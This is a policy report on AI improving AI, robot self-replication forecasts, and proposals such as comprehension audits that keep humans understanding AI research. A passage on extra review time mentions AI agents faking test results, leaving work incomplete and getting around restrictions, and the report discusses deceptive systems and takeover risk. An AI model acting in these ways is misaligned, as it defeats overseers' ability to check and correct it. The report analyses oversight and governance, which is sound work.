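### AI that improves AI

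AI research could be such a field. If AI systems invent better training methods and test them in a data centre, their successors might improve without people having to learn each new method. In a 2026 article about data bottlenecks, Forethought divides this route into three phases. First, AI companies keep scaling up their systems until AI matches people at AI research, meaning a company would progress equally fast with only its AI systems or only its human researchers. Second, AI rapidly improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Third, AI spreads into the rest of the economy.

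Forethought very roughly estimates that, at the start of the second phase, software progress would be three times as fast as before. People would still do some of the research then, because they would be better than AI at tasks with little data to learn from.

AI would also have to learn the new methods, and at first it might be worse at this than people. Today's systems learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of human-written explanations and programs that use it. A method that an AI system had just invented would have no such examples, and current systems need far more of them than a person does. Forethought calls the resulting delay a paradigm tax. It expects AI companies to overcome the problem by generating new examples or finding better learning methods, and doubts that data problems would more than double the length of the software explosion.

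Forethought expects AI to eventually learn new ideas much faster than people. Thousands of copies of an AI system could practise a new technique simultaneously, accumulating years of experience within a week of its invention, which no person could do. Human learning would then fall far behind, but this wouldn't slow the research unless companies required their staff to understand each new system before building the next.

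People matter again in the third phase, because AI has to learn their jobs from them. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, giving AI about 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. It acknowledges that companies may refuse to share data and employees may resist training their replacements, but expects competition to wear down this resistance.

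However, no single example in the 300 years would be longer than four months. Examples of that length might be enough to learn bookkeeping, but they would be much less useful for learning to run a company or develop a drug, where people may not know for years whether a decision was right.

Reed thinks the whole plan is mistaken. He argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that the data needed for most valuable tasks does not exist yet. Text about a task is usually a poor substitute for doing it, much as AlphaZero could not have mastered chess from commentary alone. AI systems in a data centre could not generate the data themselves either, because they would have no reliable way to tell whether their simulations were right. He says that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.

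Forethought's best reply is that learning methods often work in new fields even when the systems trained with them do not. AlphaZero's method could master both chess and Go, although a system trained on chess would play Go badly. Reed doubts that researchers could identify a learning method that works across the economy without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Forethought expects researchers to test on some real tasks, so the dispute is partly about how many real tasks are needed.

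If Reed is right, slow human uptake would hold back AI's own improvement, because companies would have to wait for customers to try their systems on real problems. Forethought's argument implies that AI could improve enormously before people widely adopt it, so slow uptake would only delay the benefits. Reed's case seems stronger for fields where feedback takes years, and Forethought's for office work that people can record.

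### What the AI companies' figures show

The 2026 evidence on whether AI can take over AI research comes mostly from companies with an interest in the answer.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
| OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks that needed human intervention | More than half | Self-reported by OpenAI |
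| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Self-reported in Anthropic's documentation |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |

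Anthropic published the 26% figure in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The rise since February is striking, but Claude does this work under human supervision. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

The OpenAI figure on human intervention, which Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), shows that people were still closely involved in the longer tasks, but it doesn't measure how much they had to learn to help. If an intervention takes 20 minutes, one researcher can handle 18 of them in six hours. If she needs 100 minutes before each one to work out what the agent has done, she can handle only three. A company that wanted to measure human learning as a bottleneck could fairly easily record how long researchers spend on this catching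 up.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI's contribution to research is large enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computing power. Their test multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and take it to rise about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They roughly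 estimate the actual gain at 9%.

Suppose someone makes AI algorithms 10% more efficient. The better AI speeds up research, which eventually makes the algorithms about another 6% more efficient. The next two rounds add about 3% and 2%, and the gains keep shrinking. Above the 15% threshold, each round would add more than the last.

The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year once all stages of training are included. If research effort still only triples, that would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The 9% comes from self-reported productivity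 gains and has probably been rising. The calculation is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it is of little use for predicting next year.

Cunningham and colleagues include human labour in their model but not the time people take to learn. They suggest that a shortage of people could slow research if AI lacks a necessary skill, such as judging which ideas are promising. They also expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing systems run faster, and less with designing new kinds of system. Progress might then come in spurts that end when the parts AI cannot improve hold back the rest.

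### Robots that build robots

Robots could produce more pumps and houses, which better software alone does not do. If robots did every job in making more robots, from mining to assembly, production could grow without people having to learn any manual skills. The number of robots most recently took six years to double. In its note on the industrial explosion, Forethought tries to estimate how quickly that number could double with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

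Its first method starts from American manufacturers, whose physical capital in 2022 was worth about twice the value they added that year. If they had put all of that value into new factories and machines, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times as fast, cutting the doubling time to about a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth about $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But building the necessary factories that quickly would be extremely expensive, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it to about a year or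 less.

Forethought's main text estimates that the number of robots would double in roughly a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". Over a decade, doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years would multiply it by about ten. Forethought also expects later doublings to take less time because robots will become cheaper as production grows.

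Binder gets a similar answer from different data, government tables that show what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half of output were reinvested and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months.

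The first doubling would take several years, since today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make them quickly. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. He thinks slow adoption could delay this growth but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that did not.

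Human learning enters Binder's argument when he considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. He says production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could leave all the other tasks and do that one. Like GATE's default, this assumes that displaced workers can switch tasks freely.

At one doubling a year, the share of workers doing the remaining task would have to rise from 5% to 80% in four years, with 40% of all workers learning it in the fourth year alone. They could probably learn to sort parts that quickly, but not to judge whether a new chemical plant is safe. Binder expects machines to learn the remaining tasks by then, which would avoid the problem.

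Both doubling times apply once machines do all the physical work. Before that, people would have to help build the first robots and automated factories. Forethought treats this as an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers. Binder's slower first doubling includes this stage, and he thinks more people might take factory jobs during it. Neither estimates how long people would need to learn the work. It could take considerable time, since building something for the first time may require much more skill than following a known procedure.

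### Where each estimate puts human learning

| Estimate | Speed | Role of human learning |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 50% chance of under 3 years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%; about 10 years for actual use | No parameter; part of a judgement about delays |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of progress in under 10 years | Hidden in historical productivity data |
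| *GATE* | Depends on the user's settings | Hidden in the choice between instant retraining and none |
| *AI 2027* | About a year from fully automated coding to AI far beyond the best humans | Absent; human research time is a yardstick |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Central, but without a number |
| Forethought on AI software | Most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion | Little role in the research; slow adoption could delay use |
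| Reed | Slower than forecasts that rely on AI research alone | Indirect, through the pace of adoption |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Acceleration not yet self-sustaining | Absent; human labour is a possible bottleneck |
| Forethought on robots | Doubling in one to a few years | Absent once robots do all physical work |
| Binder | Doubling in about a year, after a slower start | Hidden in the assumption that workers can switch tasks |

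The estimates differ by decades partly because they measure different things. *AI 2027* gives one year for AI to far surpass people, while Narayanan and Kapoor give decades for most organisations to learn to use it. Both could be right, since the first could happen long before the second.

### Whether progress that few people use counts

If that happened, people would disagree about whether technology had progressed quickly. One argument that it had is that a technology can matter enormously without being widely used. Only one country had the atomic bomb in 1945, and hardly anyone understood how to make it, but few would deny that it was a technological advance. A company with a vastly better AI system might likewise design weapons or medicines that changed the lives of people who had never used the system.

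Measured economic output may also understate how useful AI progress is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found people value AI chatbots at far more than companies earn from them.

The counterargument is that better AI research may produce little except more AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms while the rest of the economy grows no faster. Reed goes further and suggests that AI isolated in a data centre would learn to score well on tests without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

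Conversely, a forecast of rapid growth in robots or output is not necessarily a forecast of rapid invention. In Binder's calculation, the economy doubles every year even though nobody invents anything new. GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI.

The start of this report suggested defining technological progress as growth in what people can accomplish with the designs in use. By that definition, AI software counts as progress once somebody uses it for a purpose beyond building more AI. A single laboratory that used AI to develop a malaria vaccine would be enough, even if every other laboratory took ten years to learn how to work with the system. But forecasts that AI will transform medicine or manufacturing as a whole depend on whether other laboratories and factories use what AI produces, and therefore on how much their staff must learn first.

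## Requiring human understanding as a deliberate limit on pace

If AI systems can invent and test better training methods without anyone learning how the methods work, human learning speed will limit AI research only if somebody decides that it should. Some researchers want AI companies to impose this limit by continuing their work only while people understand it, even when it is technically possible to go faster.

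The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. People will not stay in the loop by default.
2. Requiring them to understand the work slows the acceleration of AI.
3. The extra time lets people find errors and dangers they would otherwise miss.
4. Someone can enforce the requirement.

Even if all four are true, the rule is a good idea only if people gain more from it than they lose by waiting. Its supporters discuss those losses much less.

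### Whether people would stay involved anyway

A sceptic of the first premise could point out that companies have their own reasons to understand what they build. A company that doesn't understand its product will struggle to repair it, and customers may sue when it fails. As described earlier, some open-source projects seem to have returned to reviewing most of the code that AI agents write, though no law required it.

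The reports from inside AI companies are less reassuring. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude mostly completes those tasks from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. The two personal accounts are anecdotes, but they come from the companies where a loss of understanding would matter most.

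The design of AI agents may make this worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. People who use an agent have to pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and anticipating its consequences, and most will eventually start clicking "yes" without checking.

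Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse". Experts have good reasons to turn their know-how into training data for AI, but doing so helps to replace them and leaves fewer experts to check AI's work later. Firms also gain from skipping checks when other people bear the damage, as their model of verification costs shows. The first premise therefore seems likely to hold for AI research. It is less plausible for nuclear power stations and drug factories, where the law already requires certified staff.

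### How a comprehension audit works

The most detailed proposal for requiring human understanding is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues set out in October 2026. It tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research can explain it without help from AI, much as a thesis defense tests a doctoral student.

Auditors need about as much technical skill as the company's researchers and enough access to read its code and documents. They first learn how the company works, then follow experiments, code changes and planned releases. They look for signs that people have stopped paying attention, such as a team that produces far more code but writes fewer comments on it.

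Next the auditors select a contribution, which is any piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and it might include hundreds of code changes by hundreds of AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions because they look risky and others at random, so that they can also estimate how common the problem is.

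The auditors study the contribution before telling the team about the audit, then hold the meeting soon enough afterwards that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors ask follow-up questions to try to establish what the team understood when it approved the work, rather than what it has learned since.

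The standard has three depths:

| Depth of understanding | What it applies to | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Detailed answers, including how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | That someone examined the results with proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

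At least one contributor must be able to answer each important question, though no one person has to know everything. The team then passes, passes on condition that it fixes a gap, or fails. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal testing, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A failure isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review, since people who feared punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

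A company would not have to audit everything to discover a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they missed half, they would need 45 audits instead of 22 for the same 90% chance at the 10% rate.

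No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two outside auditors would carry out about 22 audits without the power to stop anything. They estimate that, not counting onboarding, the pilot would take 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's.

### One contribution and its delay

Suppose three researchers are responsible for a program that removes test questions from an AI system's training data. Without it, the system could memorise the answers and look more capable than it is. AI agents wrote the program in three weeks. The auditors select it because many later results depend on it.

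At the meeting, the researchers explain the design well. An auditor asks what happens to test questions that someone has translated into another language. One researcher says the program removes those too, and the auditor asks to see where. They find that the program skips every file that isn't in English. Nobody in the room knows how many translated questions got through, or whether they explain the system's excellent test scores. The contribution fails because the team passed on design but not on how the software behaves.

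The auditors and the team might take three working days to settle the report. The researchers might then need ten days to count the translated questions, repair the program and repeat the tests, and the auditors two more to confirm the result. The release would then be three weeks (15 working days) late. If the company had to train the system again, the delay could be months. If the team had passed, the audit would have taken four and a half hours of the company's staff time and probably wouldn't have delayed the release.

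Such delays are small when averaged over all of a company's work. If auditors examined one contribution in ten, and one in ten of those failed and were delayed by 15 days, the average delay per contribution would be 0.15 days.

Most of the slowdown would come from what teams do to avoid failing. Suppose a team needs five days to study each contribution well enough to pass, and cannot start the next one until it has finished. The table shows how many contributions it completes in 60 working days.

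| Time AI needs per contribution | Without study | With five days of study | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 days | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 1 day | 60 | 10 | 83% |

The requirement slows research more as AI gets faster, and the team can never complete more than 12 contributions. Someone who fears a sudden takeoff would welcome this limit, because it would slow research only a little now but a great deal once AI is much faster.

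The calculation depends on the team working in sequence. If the AI agents start on the next contribution while people study the last one, much of the delay disappears, as it did when the pump engineers studied a design during construction. Companies could also hire more people to study the work. Comprehension audits allow both, because they test only whether someone understood the work when the company approved it. A rule meant mainly to slow progress would have to bar anyone from starting the next generation of AI until people understand the present one. The second premise holds for that kind of rule, but an audit programme alone might slow AI much less than its supporters or critics expect.

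### What people would find in the extra time

A serious weakness of the third premise is that people can understand a program without knowing what is dangerous about the AI system it produces. Comprehension audits cover the model's internals least, because nobody in the industry can fully explain them. A company could therefore pass every audit and still release a system that deceives its users.

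People also don't fail the audits for being wrong. In one of the fictional cases Bodkin and colleagues use to illustrate the grading, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes because he knows what happened, what remains unexplained and where to look if it happens again. The auditors only recommend that the team be more rigorous.

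On the other hand, many of the known problems are in the parts that people can understand. AI agents have faked test results, left work incomplete and got around restrictions, and someone who reads the work and asks questions has some chance of noticing. Noticing early also helps. A flaw in training code may take an afternoon to fix before training, but afterwards it may go undetected or force the company to retrain the whole system.

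Extra time could also help people outside the companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a close view of how fast AI is advancing.

The timing of the extra time may matter as much as the amount. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that time is most valuable late in a takeoff, when the risks are greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Requiring human understanding fits this argument better than a uniform slowdown does, at least in the sequential case. But a delay is useful only if people spend it looking for problems. The third premise seems right for mistakes in code and experiments, but doubtful for dangers that arise inside trained models.

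### When approval becomes a formality

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people the hardest part of the job, taking over when the machine fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it well. Later research on automation bias has studied people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

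People overseeing AI agents can miss defects even when they try to check the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports observations of 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they detected defects much better on some tasks than on others. A manager who counted their tests or asked how sure they were would have learned little about whether the code worked.

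*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) raises two further difficulties: AI often does better than simple human oversight, and people who see an AI system's answer may stop forming their own. Human checks can still add a lot to AI review, though they would be a poor replacement for it. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, a person misses 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both.

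Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to specify how much a person must understand for their approval to mean anything. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can test an AI system's output instead of judging whether it sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

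The threshold depends on the job. A doctor would have to notice when the evidence contradicts the AI's diagnosis, but would not have to diagnose every patient without AI. A hospital could test this by planting errors in a patient's chart and asking the doctor to find them unaided, and a software company could do the same with a bug in its code. Lin and colleagues want such checks to be occasional and light, and say that keeping people above the threshold need not slow work much. Their purpose therefore differs from that of someone who would require human understanding in order to slow progress.

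They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once people fall below the threshold, because AI makes up for what people don't know until something unusual happens. The claim is plausible, but they report no measurement of such a collapse and don't say where the threshold lies in any job. If oversight instead declines gradually as understanding does, a company that keeps its staff just above some pass mark may already have lost most of the oversight it wanted to protect.

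Lin and colleagues accept that their checks could turn into box-ticking. If an employer rewards speed and the same questions appear every day, people will type the same answers. Their remedies include asking about the particular piece of work, checking only when the work is new or the stakes are high, and giving credit for time spent checking. If people still can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues think the institution should change the task, narrow the role or give the responsibility to someone else, rather than keep a person in the loop just to have somebody to blame.

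Understanding should be harder to fake in a surprise oral examination than by clicking "approve". Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But that was one experiment. A team that is audited repeatedly may also get better at passing audits without understanding its own work any better.

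### Whether anyone could enforce it

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate AI models before their release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore hardly constrain developers if CAISI had too few staff to finish its evaluations on time.

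Comprehension audits have the opposite default: a contribution stays on hold until the meeting happens, even if it happens late. The hold applies only to contributions that auditors select, so the number of auditors still matters.

Auditors also have to learn what they audit, at human speed. If a company makes 2,000 contributions a year and each takes 45 hours to audit, auditing them all would take about 90,000 hours, or about 50 full-time auditors good enough to work as frontier researchers. Auditing one in ten would take five auditors. As AI produces more, auditors will have to cover a shrinking share of the work or rely more on AI to understand it.

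There are also few companies to audit and few organisations able to audit them. An auditor that depends on a company for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by people the company doesn't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would make audits practical. Neither promise explicitly includes testing what staff understand. A project would be hard to hide if it needed a large share of a company's computing power.

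Enforcement therefore looks feasible at a handful of large companies if governments back it, but much less feasible for everyone who can download an open model and let it run experiments. Comprehension audits do not address that threat.

### Understanding, approval or delay

Most of the well-known proposals for controlling the pace of AI don't require human understanding. One example is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western researchers issued after meeting in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One of the statement's limits is that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A person might meet this condition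 by supplying the computers and signing a form, without knowing what the system had changed. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding meaningless, so they present their audits as a way to honour the statement.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* goes further and would require developers to show the authorities that their systems will not cross these limits. This requires evidence about the system, which a company might be able to provide with tests alone.

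The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) quotes its requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Under Article 14, the design must allow overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, the article doesn't specify how well they must understand it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates three things that an overseer needs: access to the right information, the ability to notice it, and the ability to interpret it correctly. A well-designed system can provide the information and help the overseer notice it, but interpreting it correctly also depends on what the overseer knows.

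The pacing proposals of 2026 are mostly about time. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed checkpoints based on what AI systems can do, along with the independent evaluators mentioned above.

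AI Futures Project describes two more specific options. One is to make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. The publication requirement removes much of the incentive to disguise other work as safety research, since competitors would benefit from that work too. The other option is to bar AI models from helping with AI research until nine months after they finish training.

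The nine-month lag would matter most in a fast takeoff. If new models doubled the speed of AI research every nine months, researchers who had to use nine-month-old models would work half as fast as they could with the newest ones. If the speed doubled every three months, they would work an eighth as fast, although the slower research would make the doublings less frequent. The lag gives people nine months to study a model before researchers use it to build its successors, but doesn't require anyone to study it.

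AI Futures Project would ideally move to a limit on risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. A company with a good safety case could then go faster. Its staff would probably need to understand their systems to make that case, but the rule would not test their understanding directly.

| Proposal | Main condition | Does it require understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing statement | Human approval and assistance before AI improves itself | Not explicitly |
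| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can understand and oversee | The design must allow it, to an unspecified degree |
| Lin and colleagues | Staff stay above a minimum and pass occasional unaided checks | Yes, though they propose a principle rather than a regulation |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Releases pause if the team cannot explain its work | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Tools for an international effort to control the pace | No |
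| Amodei's September essay | Capability checkpoints and independent evaluators | No |
| AI Futures Project, computing limits and lag | Less computing power or older models for AI research | No, only delay |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated risk stays below a maximum | Only indirectly |

Delay is much easier to verify than understanding. An auditor can check in minutes when a model finished training, but needs days to find out whether three researchers understand a program. Governments in a hurry would therefore probably do better to start with a delay or a computing limit. Requiring understanding has the advantage of making somebody use the time to learn.

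### Competitors who drop the human step

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to agents, which act by themselves. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice, and it can learn faster by choosing its own experiments. A trading firm that has a person approve every order will lose money to one that doesn't, even if both firms would rather keep the person.

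*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions that keep people involved may lose out to competitors that don't. People could lose their influence this way even if no AI system rebels.

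Both arguments suggest that a company cannot keep a human step that puts it at a disadvantage for long if its rivals drop it. They are much weaker objections to a rule that applies to all the rivals, and they explain why a voluntary promise would not be enough. A national law could deal with competition between companies in one country, but competition between countries is harder to address.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. If the lead is six months and China keeps its present pace, a requirement for human understanding that slowed American research by a quarter would use up the lead in two years. If the requirement slowed American research by half, the lead would last one year.

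These figures may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms. AI Futures Project thinks China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. A slower pace might even lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. But without an international agreement, a country that requires human understanding can probably sustain the requirement for a year or two, but not for decades.

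China may also want to slow down. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a September 2026 document from TC260, China's main body for cybersecurity and AI standards. The document says that whether AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control demands attention and vigilance". A standards body's concern does not commit China to letting rivals catch up, but it is a reason not to treat a race as inevitable.

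### Useful technologies that arrive later

Requiring understanding would also delay things people want. If a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 2,500 more deaths. A strict rule could do far more harm. For example, a regulator that insisted on fully understanding a drug's mechanism would still not have approved metformin.

The calculation is different for AI research if it could lead to a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and requiring human understanding delays it by one year. The delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. But if moving faster carries some risk of a disaster that kills all eight billion people, the delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses as long as it lowers that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

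AI Futures Project considers much larger reductions in risk. In an example it offers only as an illustration, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and good regulation lowers this to about 40%. Someone who thinks the original chance is one in a thousand should reject the delay in the previous paragraph, because even eliminating the risk would not justify it. People who disagree about requiring human understanding therefore disagree largely about how dangerous AI is, which studies of human learning will not settle.

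The delay also does less harm if the requirement covers only research on more capable AI. Doctors and engineers could keep using existing systems in the meantime, and the proposed computing limits would leave most of a company's computers available to them. The case for a requirement is therefore strongest for work where a mistake could be both enormous and irreversible, and there is little reason to require people to understand every painkiller or phone game.

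In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) question whether there has to be a trade-off. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would fit this approach because it would train auditors and test the method without stopping any work. The risk is that AI stops being safe enough, and it becomes too late to regulate it, before a government decides to use the capacity it has built.

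### Tutors that teach or persuade

Better AI tutors would reduce how much a requirement for understanding slows progress. If a tutor cut the five days of study in the earlier example to two and a half, a team whose AI agents needed one day per contribution could complete 17 in 60 days instead of ten. Catalini and colleagues expect practice on AI simulations to help people master skills sooner. Faster learning would have no drawback for anyone who wants people to understand AI research, but anyone who wants the delay itself might prefer a fixed lag, which better tutors couldn't shorten.

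A tutor could leave people convinced that they understand something when they don't. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about such illusions in science, and concludes that people need to show that they understand, with evidence suited to what the understanding is for. The people who followed a headset's instructions for making coffee were poor judges of what they had learned, and a research team may be no better at judging its own understanding. Examining people without AI is a reasonable protection against this.

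Testing the researchers' understanding is not a complete safeguard. The AI system that explains a design to them may be the same one that produced it, and Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI while they prepare. If the system's explanation is wrong, the researchers and the auditors could both learn the same mistake, and the researchers would pass by repeating it. Auditors could guard against this by asking the researchers to predict what the program will do in a case nobody has tried, then running the program on that case.
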